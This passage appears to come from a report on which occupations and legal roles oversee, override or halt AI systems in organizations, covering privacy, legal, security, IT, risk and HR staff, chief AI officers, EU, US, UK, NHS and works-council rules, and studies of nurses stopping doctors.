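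Troester-Falk advises her privacy colleagues to hand off some AI oversight work. If a customer asks a company to delete their data, for example, privacy staff know how to find the records and the vendors that hold them. But if the data has also trained a model, deletion may require retraining the model or using specialized techniques that many vendors don't have. Privacy staff should know enough to ask about this, she argues, but engineers should design the remedy. Privacy staff can also insist on a test for bias, while data scientists choose the measures and run it. This division of work can be difficult because the data scientists may be overloaded and the company may not have an AI security team, so the work stays with privacy staff by default.

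Privacy teams are also short of people. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals in its own community, ISACA found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five, and 65 percent of respondents called their job more stressful than five years earlier. Higher pay may explain why they accept the extra work. Kanthasamy and Jones report a median salary of about $170,000 for people who worked in both privacy and AI governance and $123,000 for those who worked only in privacy. Some of that gap must reflect seniority, since organizations are more likely to give experienced staff a second field.

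### Lawyers and compliance officers

Lawyers claim to know what a statute or contract requires and who could sue. They are the only office occupation here that generally needs a licence, though the licence covers legal advice and not the approval of AI systems. They draft policies, review vendors' contracts and join assessments when their speciality comes up. For example, Mastercard's team calls in an intellectual property lawyer if a project might infringe someone's rights.

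Lawyers' advantage is access to senior management. They can't veto a decision themselves, but their warnings may reach someone who can. In IAPP's survey, the most senior person working on AI governance reported to the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, in 23 percent of organizations, compared with 17 percent for the chief executive and 14 percent for the chief information officer.

Compliance officers tend to lead AI oversight in bigger companies. Companies where "ethics and compliance" had primary responsibility averaged about 43,000 employees, compared with about 18,000 where "legal and compliance" did. Smaller firms may simply combine their legal and compliance departments.

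IAPP recommends that privacy or ethics and compliance lead AI oversight, largely because respondents were more confident that their organization could comply with the AI Act when one of those functions led. Seventy-four percent were confident where ethics and compliance led, 67 percent where privacy led, and 36 percent where IT led. This is poor evidence for choosing a leader. The Act hadn't entered into force in spring 2024, so respondents were guessing how well they would comply, and many were probably rating their own department. Thirty-eight percent of those who worked in audit or internal control were "not at all confident", which IAPP treats as a reason not to have audit lead, but they may equally have been less confident because their job is to test controls.

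### Security and IT staff, and engineers

Security staff claim to know how an attacker would misuse a system. Troester-Falk assigns them the tests for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and attempts to copy the model. They can earn ISACA's certificate in AI security management.

Gu, the chief information security officer (CISO) for China at the consumer health company Haleon, argues in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* that security leaders have to help turn privacy principles into controls that an organization can enforce. In Gu's experience, organizations rarely adopt AI through a well-designed approval process. A sales team wants to summarize customer feedback, or lawyers want to read contracts faster, and someone then has to decide what data employees may put into the tool. Even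 if a privacy officer writes that rule, the security team can block uploads that break it. This gives security staff more practical power than the 5 percent in IAPP's survey suggests, even when someone else has the title.

IT departments and engineers install the systems, connect them to data and run the monitoring. They know how the system works, or at least how its parts fit together, and mostly rely on degrees and experience rather than an AI oversight certificate. In IAPP's survey, organizations where IT had primary responsibility were less likely to use AI for the purposes listed, and more likely to be unsure whether they used it at all. They also complained more often that AI governance lacked a clear mandate. The more likely explanation is that AI, like any other software, belongs to IT until somebody decides otherwise, so the IT group includes many organizations that haven't yet thought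 about who should oversee it. Another possible explanation is that IT departments do the job badly.

### Risk managers, model validators and auditors

Risk managers claim they can compare different kinds of danger and say which ones the organization should pay to reduce. They keep registers of AI uses and rate each one. At banks, model validators do some of this work. They test the mathematical models used in lending and trading, independently of the people who built them. Validators already had a testing procedure when they began reviewing AI and, at many banks, some say over whether a model goes into use. Few other industries have an equivalent role. ISACA and the Global Association of Risk Professionals each offer risk managers a certificate in AI risk.

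Internal auditors claim to know whether a control works as its owner describes. They might pick twenty AI systems from the register, ask for evidence that someone approved each one, and report any gaps to the board. A quarter of IAPP's respondents expected internal auditors to have additional responsibility. The Institute of Internal Auditors certifies internal auditors generally, and ISACA has a certificate in AI audit. Casovan told AdExchanger that companies were drawing assurance teams into AI work, which raised the question of what training accountants and auditors would need.

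ISACA plans to launch a fourth certificate, in AI governance, in early 2027. ISACA's strategy chief, Chris Dimitriadis, calls it "an umbrella around the operations of professions from cyber to audit to risk" (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*). It would compete with the IAPP's AIGP, which already attracts lawyers, compliance officers and project managers. Abbott would see this as a contest over who defines the whole field, with each association hoping to place its members above the specialists.

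In the IAPP's view, a profession forms around specialist knowledge, credentials, recognition by regulators and a code of ethics. It notes that demand for privacy staff grew enormously once European law required many organizations to designate a privacy officer. So far AI governance has credentials but only patchy recognition from regulators.

For its newest research, IAPP staff collected job adverts from January to July 2026 that explicitly called for AI governance work and compared them with four years of survey answers. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* sorts the work into eight types (policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance) and finds it spread over many roles with overlapping duties. As a professional association, the IAPP would gain from finding a single new occupation, so its failure to find one is fairly convincing.

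### Human resources

None of the organizations in IAPP's survey had put human resources staff in charge of AI oversight, although hiring is one of the uses of AI that lawmakers worry about most, and personnel managers worked out how to comply with the Civil Rights Act. Human resources staff know employment practice, and their general certificates cover it, but they mostly deal with AI as users. They choose hiring software, read its scores, set some of them aside and hear complaints from applicants.

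One explanation is that by the time employers worried about AI, privacy staff had an assessment form that already covered personal data about applicants, and human resources staff had nothing comparable. There are exceptions, such as the drug company Moderna, which merged its IT and human resources departments under one executive, who is also accountable for AI, according to BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026).

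### Chief AI officers

BSI, the British standards body, describes four arrangements for overseeing AI: a chief AI officer, an existing executive who takes on the extra responsibility, a council from several departments, or each business unit overseeing its own AI. It found little evidence that any of them prevents failures better than the others. BSI sells training and assessment for an AI management standard that works with all four, so it has no obvious reason to favour one.

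The post of chief AI officer is spreading quickly from a low base. HSBC named its first in March 2026, and Deloitte's UK firm did so in June. That same month, BSI counted more than 20,000 people on LinkedIn with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in a top executive title, although these titles are self-reported. Many of the posts combine AI with another responsibility, such as Mastercard's chief AI and data officer. In 2024, the US government gave federal agencies their first detailed instructions on chief AI officers, and allowed them to give the title to an existing official such as the chief information officer.

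Chief AI officers claim to understand both the technology and the business, and no single certificate has become standard for them. According to BSI, companies typically create the post to set strategy, speed up adoption, manage AI budgets and prepare staff for change. An executive whose bonus depends on AI adoption has a reason to hesitate before halting a system. The conflict of interest is greater when the chief AI officer is also the chief information officer, because the same person may have bought the system. A chief AI officer can still oversee AI effectively, since they can give orders to engineers whom a privacy officer could only advise. But the title alone doesn't show whether the holder's main job is to control AI or to promote it.

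### Why the surveys can't be added up

Professional associations mostly survey their own members. The IAPP sought answers from its members for its 2025 governance survey (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, 2025). Casovan acknowledged to AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias".

A hypothetical example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose privacy staff lead AI oversight in 200 of 1,000 firms, IT staff in 400, and others in the remaining 400. A privacy association and an IT association each survey their members and get at most one reply per firm. People are more willing to answer questions about work they lead, so each association hears from 20 percent of the firms where its members lead oversight and 10 percent of the rest.

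| | Privacy leads | IT leads | Someone else leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 firms | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Privacy association (120 replies) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| IT association (140 replies) | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Both surveys combined (260 replies) | 23% | 46% | 31% |

Everyone has answered truthfully, yet the share of firms where privacy staff lead AI oversight is more than twice as high in the privacy association's survey as in the IT association's. Combining the surveys brings that share close to the truth but still undercounts firms where neither privacy nor IT leads, because nobody surveyed the people who lead oversight there as a group. Real surveys also count a firm several times if several of its employees reply. If IAPP's sample similarly overrepresents organizations where privacy leads, their true share is probably below 22 percent.

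The wording of the question matters at least as much. In the same 1,000 firms, privacy staff might sit on the AI committee in 700, have primary responsibility in 200 and be able to halt a system in 30. An association could report any of these numbers as "privacy's role in AI governance".

Estimates of how many organizations have an AI governance committee vary widely. In IAPP's 2024 survey, 39 percent had one. Cisco (2026) surveyed more than 5,200 IT and security staff with privacy duties and found that only 23 percent of organizations lacked one, which implies that about 77 percent had one. BSI cites research on 3,000 companies in which 40 percent had a board or committee overseeing AI, and a poll of about 900 IT leaders and business users in which 83 percent had a steering committee or intended to set one up. The samples come from different years and kinds of company, and the 83 percent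 figure includes committees that were only planned. Cisco's respondents called only 12 percent of existing committees mature and proactive, so many of the rest may do very little.

People at different levels of the same organization may also give different answers. In BSI's 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, 31 percent of chief executives said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. IAPP's respondents, most of whom were less senior, said executive leadership had primary responsibility for AI governance in only 4 percent of organizations. Both could be accurate, because a chief executive can be responsible for the strategy while a privacy manager does the reviews. This division becomes a problem after an accident, when each may have assumed the other had the power to stop the system.

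### Who may halt a system

Who oversees AI has become a more pressing question as companies let AI act on its own. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). For each of five categories of AI, more than half said that their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents, at 59 percent. These figures reflect what respondents believe about their own teams, so the real ones could be higher or lower.

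Eighty-seven percent of respondents said their organization needed a more effective way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 37 percent said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision. The same share, 87 percent, wanted faster authorization, and 91 percent of those who did also wanted better control. They may see the current process as both slow and ineffective.

None of these figures shows who may halt an AI system. ISACA came closest when it asked how quickly an organization could do so, and most respondents didn't know. Mastercard, IBM and Boston Consulting Group describe their reviews before launch in some detail, but they don't identify who would switch off a running system. Mastercard's council and core team advise other departments on what to fix, and Boston Consulting Group's council provides "review and guidance" on high-risk uses.

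The table below combines the surveys and company cases with each occupation's usual duties. The entries on overriding and halting are the least certain, and individual organizations will differ.

| Occupation | Approving | Monitoring | Overriding or halting | Investigating and answering for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Runs impact assessments, often for the whole organization | Says what others should monitor | Usually advisory | Investigates misuse of personal data |
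| Legal and compliance | Interprets the law and reviews contracts | Checks that staff follow the rules | Usually advisory, with access to executives | Deals with regulators and lawsuits |
| Security | Tests resistance to attack | Watches access and intrusions | Can often cut off a system's access | Leads on intrusions |
| IT and engineering | Builds or installs, and runs technical tests | Runs the dashboards | Has the technical means, often on someone else's order | Traces technical faults |
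| Risk and model validation | Rates the risk; validators test models | Updates ratings and retests | Validators can restrict models at some banks | Records losses and near misses |
| Internal audit | Stays out, to remain independent | Tests other people's monitoring | None | Reports failed controls to the board |
| Human resources | Helps choose hiring software | Hears complaints from staff and applicants | Can set aside single scores | Handles grievances and discipline |
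| Chief AI officer | Often chairs or sits on the council | Receives reports | May order a halt, depending on the remit | Answers to the chief executive or board |

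## What the law requires of organizations that use AI

Few laws specify who in an organization may halt an AI system. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule, but it lets the organization choose the person. Older rules on data protection, banking, health software and employment name a post or a body, but most of those posts and bodies can only advise or delay. Separate laws cover the companies that develop the most advanced models. Some nurses have sought rights over clinical AI through union contracts and state bills.

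### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Its human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring and many AI medical devices.

Article 14 mainly binds providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot faults, interpret its output and stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. They must also be able to override the system by disregarding or reversing an output in a particular case, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The button might not halt the whole system, because on a recruiter's screen it could end one session while the software keeps scoring applicants for other users. The article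 requires all this only as far as it is appropriate and proportionate.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A deployer must suspend use of a system and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions.

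That duty to suspend falls on the organization, as do the fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't give the assigned overseer a personal right to order a suspension, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own staff. An employer could probably comply by letting recruiters reject individual scores but allowing only a vice-president to suspend the software. The Act gives no special protection from dismissal to an overseer who stops a system, although EU whistleblower rules cover people who report breaches of it.

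The Act doesn't specify an occupation, so the overseer could be a nurse, a lawyer or an engineer. But Article 26 gives some occupations an advantage. Deployers must use the provider's information in the data protection impact assessment that privacy law often requires, and privacy staff already run those assessments. Financial institutions can meet the duty to monitor by following their existing governance rules, which keeps the work with risk and compliance staff. Only one provision lets an outsider stop the use of a system. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect with face recognition or similar tools generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop at once and delete the data.

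Most of these requirements aren't binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27. The duties for systems used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement now start on December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, start on August 2, 2028, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendment didn't change the sentence on overseers' competence and authority.

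A sepsis alert like the one in Henderson would probably count as a medical device in Europe. A European hospital would have until August 2028 to assign someone to oversee it, and could choose a physician or an IT manager rather than a nurse like Adam Hart.

### Data protection officers

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required many organizations to appoint a data protection officer. These include public bodies, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. The officer must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, which favours lawyers and privacy specialists over engineers.

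Under the GDPR, an employer may not tell data protection officers how to do their tasks, or dismiss or penalize them for doing those tasks. The officers report directly to the highest level of management. Germany goes further and generally allows dismissal only for a serious cause. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that countries may add such protection as long as it doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims.

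The data protection officer's role is advisory. An organization planning a risky use of personal data must carry out an impact assessment and ask for the officer's advice, but management can overrule that advice. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organization can't reduce, it must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the use. The officer is also the authority's contact inside the organization, so managers who ignore the advice know that the authority may hear about it.

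The officer's independence also makes it hard to give them more power. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German company X-FAB, that a data protection officer can't hold other duties that involve deciding why and how the organization processes personal data. An officer who approves or rejects AI systems may be making those decisions. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. Many organizations have given AI governance to their privacy teams. Other members of those teams can take on sign-off more safely than the officer, whose independence the law protects.

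### Chief AI officers in US federal agencies

American federal agencies work under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. It replaced the 2024 instructions and kept the post of chief AI officer but changed its emphasis. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". They must have significant expertise in AI and, in the largest agencies, senior executive rank. Agencies can still give the title to an existing executive, which favours those in IT and data.

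The chief AI officer mostly advises, coordinates and keeps an inventory, but one of the officer's powers can lead an agency to stop using an AI tool. The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before launch, assess its impact, keep monitoring it and apply several other safeguards, and they must stop any use that lacks them. If a benefits office decides that its fraud-detection tool is not high-impact, it must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The officer can revisit and reverse that decision at any time, and the office must then add the safeguards or switch the tool off.

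The officer can also approve a small pilot that lacks the safeguards, or waive some of them if applying them would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. They can revoke a waiver at any time.

OMB wants an official other than the chief AI officer to accept the risk of a particular system. This official should be "at the lowest appropriate level" and preferably responsible for the programme's results, which may give them a reason to approve the system. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and their comments go to the official, who can accept the risk despite any objections. The memorandum doesn't protect the reviewer, the official or the chief AI officer from removal.

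Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the safeguards. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.

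The Environmental Protection Agency instead removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Both agencies may have had good reasons, since these look like fairly ordinary office software, but the change also exempted the tools from the safeguards. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that had posted no update. The one waiver that FedScoop describes exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, although the Department of Energy hadn't labelled that tool high-impact.

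### Model validators in banks

For fifteen years, American bank regulators had the most demanding of these rules. In their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, they expected independent validators to challenge a bank's models. The Federal Reserve called this "effective challenge" and said it depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence.

Under the full text of the guidance, as reproduced by the deposit insurer FDIC (2024), validators should have "explicit authority to challenge developers and users" and should report to someone senior enough to get problems fixed. If they found significant faults, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints. The staff who controlled model risk should also have authority to restrict a model's use. The guidance suggested judging validators' influence by how often their findings had changed a model.

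It also told banks to study overrides. If staff often set aside a model's output, or if results improved when they did, the model probably needed repair. Studying overrides connects the person who overrides single outputs with the person who can restrict the whole system. In Henderson, nobody seems to have counted how often nurses and doctors disagreed with the sepsis alert.

These rules favoured people who knew enough mathematics to challenge a developer's work. The guidance did not have the force of law, but bank examiners used it in their reviews, so a validator in a dispute with a trading desk could expect some support from the examiners.

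On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced that guidance. They also withdrew older guidance on credit-scoring models and on models that detect money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, which should still come from experts with enough standing "to effect any change". But it drops the sentence that gave control staff the authority to restrict models. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

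The new guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. Banks are supposed to govern both under their general risk practices. Validators at many banks will probably keep their powers, since regulators haven't asked banks to remove them. But a validator who wants to restrict an AI agent now has to rely on the bank's own policy.

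British financial regulators considered creating a separate responsibility for AI but decided against it (Noon, 2026, *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*). Instead, the senior manager who already answers for a business area also answers for the AI in it. For example, the head of retail lending has to show that they took reasonable steps to oversee the lending model, and regulators can investigate and sanction them personally if they can't. A business head can usually stop a system in their own area, but they also depend on it for results. Compliance and risk staff assemble the evidence, and some of them hold these senior posts themselves.

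### Clinical safety officers in the NHS

In England's National Health Service (NHS), a mandatory standard called DCB0160 requires organizations that deploy health IT to have a clinical safety officer. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the same of manufacturers. The officer must be an experienced clinician with a current professional registration and knowledge of risk management, so a doctor, nurse or pharmacist can do the job, but a software engineer without a clinical registration cannot. The standards are older than the current wave of AI but also apply to it, and NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which write up consultations, relies on them.

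Before a launch, the officer and colleagues list how the system could harm patients in a hazard log. For a sepsis alert, one entry might be that staff follow the alert and give a dialysis patient too much fluid. The team rates how likely and how severe this harm would be, chooses a remedy, such as an on-screen warning when the patient is on dialysis, and rates the risk again. The results go into a safety case report for the officer to approve. The team should reopen the log after incidents and software updates.

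The officer's approval comes close to a sign-off, because an organization that launches without it can't show that it met the standard. But senior management authorizes the launch, and the standard doesn't give the officer a personal right to switch off a running system, so an officer who finds a new hazard has to persuade someone else to act. The officer's main protection is their professional registration, which gives them grounds to refuse approval, but the hospital could still appoint a more accommodating officer.

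### Works councils

Works councils are elected to represent a company's employees to its management. Their members may know little about AI, yet councils have won court orders halting AI tools in several French workplaces.

According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a French company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing new technology. The council's opinion is only advisory. In the first of a series of cases, a company wanted to test several AI applications. Its council repeatedly asked for a consultation without success, then sued, according to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025). Management then opened a consultation, but employees were already using some of the tools in what the company called a pilot. On February 14, 2025, the court in Nanterre ruled that tools in use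 for several months were past the experimental stage, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. The court suspended them until the consultation was over.

The council only had to prove that management had skipped a step, not that the tools were dangerous or inaccurate. Once the consultation ends, management can switch the tools back on even if the council objects. If the council gives no opinion within a month, or usually two months when it has appointed an expert, French law treats its opinion as negative and the employer may proceed.

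Even a temporary suspension of AI tools can harm an organization. The publisher Infopro Digital had argued that generative AI was not a new technology. A court ordered it to disable all such tools until it had finished consulting, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of breach, according to the journalists' union SNJ. CS Group France suspended two new tools itself while it waited for the court's decision (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026). In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal also ordered a company to suspend AI tools until it had completed a consultation.

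In February 2026 a council lost a case in Paris over a voluntary four-month trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The court found that no consultation was necessary, partly because the tool wasn't tied to particular tasks or jobs, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*. The ruling gives employers a reason to keep their trials short and voluntary, and councils a reason to check that those trials end.

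German works councils have a stronger right. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. Many workplace AI systems fall under this rule because they record who did what and when. But in January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, because they used private accounts that the employer couldn't see. The right exists to protect employees, so a council could block software that scores call-centre staff but would have little power over a model that wrongly refuses loans to customers.

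Works council members in both countries have strong protection from dismissal. A French employer, for instance, needs a labour inspector's permission to dismiss one. The disputes also create work for employment lawyers and human resources staff, who otherwise do little of the AI oversight.

### Power and protection compared

| Rule | Who holds the role | Can they stop a system? | What protects them | Who gains work |
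|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028) | Overseers whom the deployer chooses | They can override outputs; the organization must suspend a dangerous use | Whistleblower rules only | Whoever already has a procedure, often privacy or compliance |
| GDPR | Data protection officer | No, advisory | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job | Privacy specialists and lawyers |
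| US federal memorandum | Chief AI officer | Indirectly, by classing a use as high-impact or revoking a waiver | Nothing specific | IT and data executives |
| US bank guidance until April 2026 | Validators and model-risk staff | Validators challenged; control staff could restrict use | Independence from developers, and examiners' interest | People with mathematical training |
| US bank guidance since then | Experts with "standing and influence" | Depends on the bank's policy | Depends on the bank's policy | The same people, with less outside support |
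| NHS safety standards | Clinical safety officer | Close to a sign-off before launch; afterwards advisory | Professional registration | Registered clinicians |
| French works councils | Elected employees | They can get a court to suspend tools until consultation ends | Dismissal needs official permission | Employment lawyers and human resources |
| German works councils | Elected employees | They can block technology that monitors staff, subject to conciliation | Strong protection from dismissal | Employment lawyers and human resources |

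The people best protected from punishment by their employer mostly have little power over a running AI system. A data protection officer is very hard to punish for objecting, but management doesn't have to follow the officer's advice. Chief AI officers and bank risk staff have more influence over whether a system runs, but their employers can replace them. Legislators may hesitate to let someone shut down an employer's operations if the employer can't dismiss that person. German works councils have both protection and power, but their power covers only technology that affects employees.

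The AI Act requires overseers to have "authority" but doesn't say how much, and it doesn't protect those who suspend a system in good faith. After the Civil Rights Act, American personnel managers filled a similar gap with procedures they already had. European privacy, legal and risk departments have until at least December 2027 to do the same, because the requirement was postponed. If they define authority as the right to reject individual outputs, most overseers will have no authority beyond that.

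### Green's criticism of mandated oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made two main objections. The first is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. In experiments, they often follow an algorithm's wrong advice and reject its good advice, and they struggle to judge its accuracy. The second is that requiring human oversight can legitimize a flawed system. An agency can justify adopting a tool it would otherwise have hesitated to use by citing the employee who checks it, then blame that employee when the tool fails.

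Green wants to require agencies to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all, and to give evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then have a chance to review the plan before the agency used the algorithm.

A recent American memorandum is close to what Green feared. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) explains that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. OPM adds that oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool, since the official's review has to supply its own justification. But in practice an expected human review removes the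 duty to test and monitor the tool, and those tests would help show whether reviewers were catching its mistakes.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will logically have a large influence on who gets hired. Under OMB's memorandum, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. In a stricter 2023 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

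One reply to Green is that people in the loop do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists other roles, such as justifying a decision, slowing a process down or treating the affected person with dignity. A recruiter who catches few of the software's mistakes may still be able to explain a rejection to an applicant. The point is fair, but it doesn't help much when an agency has presented the recruiter as the protection against mistakes.

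Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He therefore proposes institutional rules requiring them to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and face review by others. Banks already had part of this arrangement, since internal auditors checked whether validators were doing their job.

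Defenders of the AI Act can also say that it doesn't rely on overseers alone. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to manage risks and meet accuracy standards, so the human check supplements testing. This is the most convincing reply, though it depends on duties that haven't started yet. Green's second objection applies best where a human check replaces testing, as under OPM's advice. The first applies to the Act too, because an overseer can have training and authority and still miss most errors. A deployer could measure this by adding known bad outputs to the overseer's queue and counting how many the overseer misses, but the Act doesn't require it.

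## What nurses do when they may stop a doctor

Nurses are the best-studied case of a lower-status occupation whose members are asked by their employers to stop members of a higher-status one. Doctors have the legal authority to order treatments and nurses carry out many of them, so they often disagree at the bedside, with little time to settle the disagreement. Nurses spend longer with the patient and may notice a mistake first. They also hold their own licences, which they can lose for following a plainly dangerous order. Because hospitals count infections and deaths, researchers can sometimes compare what nurses did with what happened to patients.

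In these studies, a nurse stops one act for one patient, which is closer to an override than a halt. None tested whether nurses would suspend a treatment across a whole hospital.

### An overdose ordered by telephone

*An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, describes the most famous experiment. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned the nurse on duty on each of 22 wards and asked her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. None of the nurses knew him, and hospital rules didn't allow orders by telephone. The label on the box gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was a placebo, but an observer stopped them.

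Hofling and colleagues also described the situation to other nurses and asked what they would do. Ten of 12 qualified nurses said they would refuse, as did all 21 student nurses. These predictions were almost the reverse of what nurses did when they received the order by telephone.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977, in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, and got a very different result.

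| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Astroten, which the nurses didn't know | Valium, which they did |
| Caller | A doctor nobody had met | A doctor known at the hospital |
| Colleagues | Little chance to consult them | Free to consult them |
| Nurses ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The samples are tiny, but the gap is far too big to be chance. The second experiment changed several conditions at once, and nursing had changed in the eleven years between the two, so it can't show which difference mattered. Knowledge of the drug is a likely explanation. A nurse who has given Valium many times can tell that the dose is wrong, while one who has never heard of Astroten has only a printed label to weigh against the doctor's order. A nearby colleague can also confirm a doubt that the nurse might otherwise have dismissed.

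Nurses in both experiments had good grounds to refuse and similar status, so low status alone doesn't explain why the first group obeyed.

### Stopping a catheter at Johns Hopkins

A central venous catheter is a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. It delivers drugs and fluids to very sick patients, but it can also let bacteria into the blood and cause an infection. Doctors can prevent most of these infections with simple steps, such as washing their hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes and cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine.

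Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues (2004), in *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit*, describe how a surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore tried to get doctors to take these steps every time. From 1999 the hospital trained its staff and put all the supplies on one cart, because doctors had been collecting them from eight places. Later the unit began asking every day whether any catheter could come out, and gave the bedside nurse a checklist to fill in during each insertion. In December 2001 it allowed nurses to stop a non-emergency insertion if the doctor broke a rule.

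For two weeks before nurses could stop a doctor, they filled in the checklist without telling the doctors. The doctors followed every rule in 62 percent of 26 procedures and broke at least one in the other ten or so. In the first month after nurses got the power to stop them, nurses intervened in 12 of 38 procedures, or 32 percent. At the earlier rate, doctors would have broken a rule in 14 or 15 of those 38. The nurses seem to have intervened nearly as often as they had reason to, and if the doctors had become more careful once they knew about the checklist, the nurses missed even fewer violations.

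This is the best direct evidence that nurses will use the power to stop a doctor, but it covers one unit for one month, and the nurses filled in the forms themselves. Berenholtz and colleagues didn't record what each violation was, so a quiet reminder about a missing gown may count the same as a confrontation.

The unit had also made the power fairly easy to use. The doctors the nurses had to stop were residents, who are still in training. The unit told both nurses and residents about the rule, and if a resident wouldn't correct a mistake, the nurse was to page the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. Nurses said afterwards that they were more comfortable intervening because the checklist had set an expectation.

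Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor who helped run the project, recalls in Relias Media's *Iconoclast or bridge builder?* that he promised nurses his support at any hour, and that nobody ever paged him. Residents may have given way at once, or nurses may have dropped the matter. The 12 interventions in the first month make the first explanation more likely.

The unit's infection rate fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) in early 1998 to zero in late 2002. But nurses could stop insertions for only the last 13 months of those five years. The rate also fell from 5.7 to 1.6 in a comparison unit, which had received only the training.

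### The Michigan programme

Pronovost then took the same approach to intensive-care units across Michigan. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports on 103 units in 67 hospitals, nearly all in the state. Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, each team also included a senior manager and an infection-control practitioner. Staff were to stop any doctor who broke the rules, except in an emergency.

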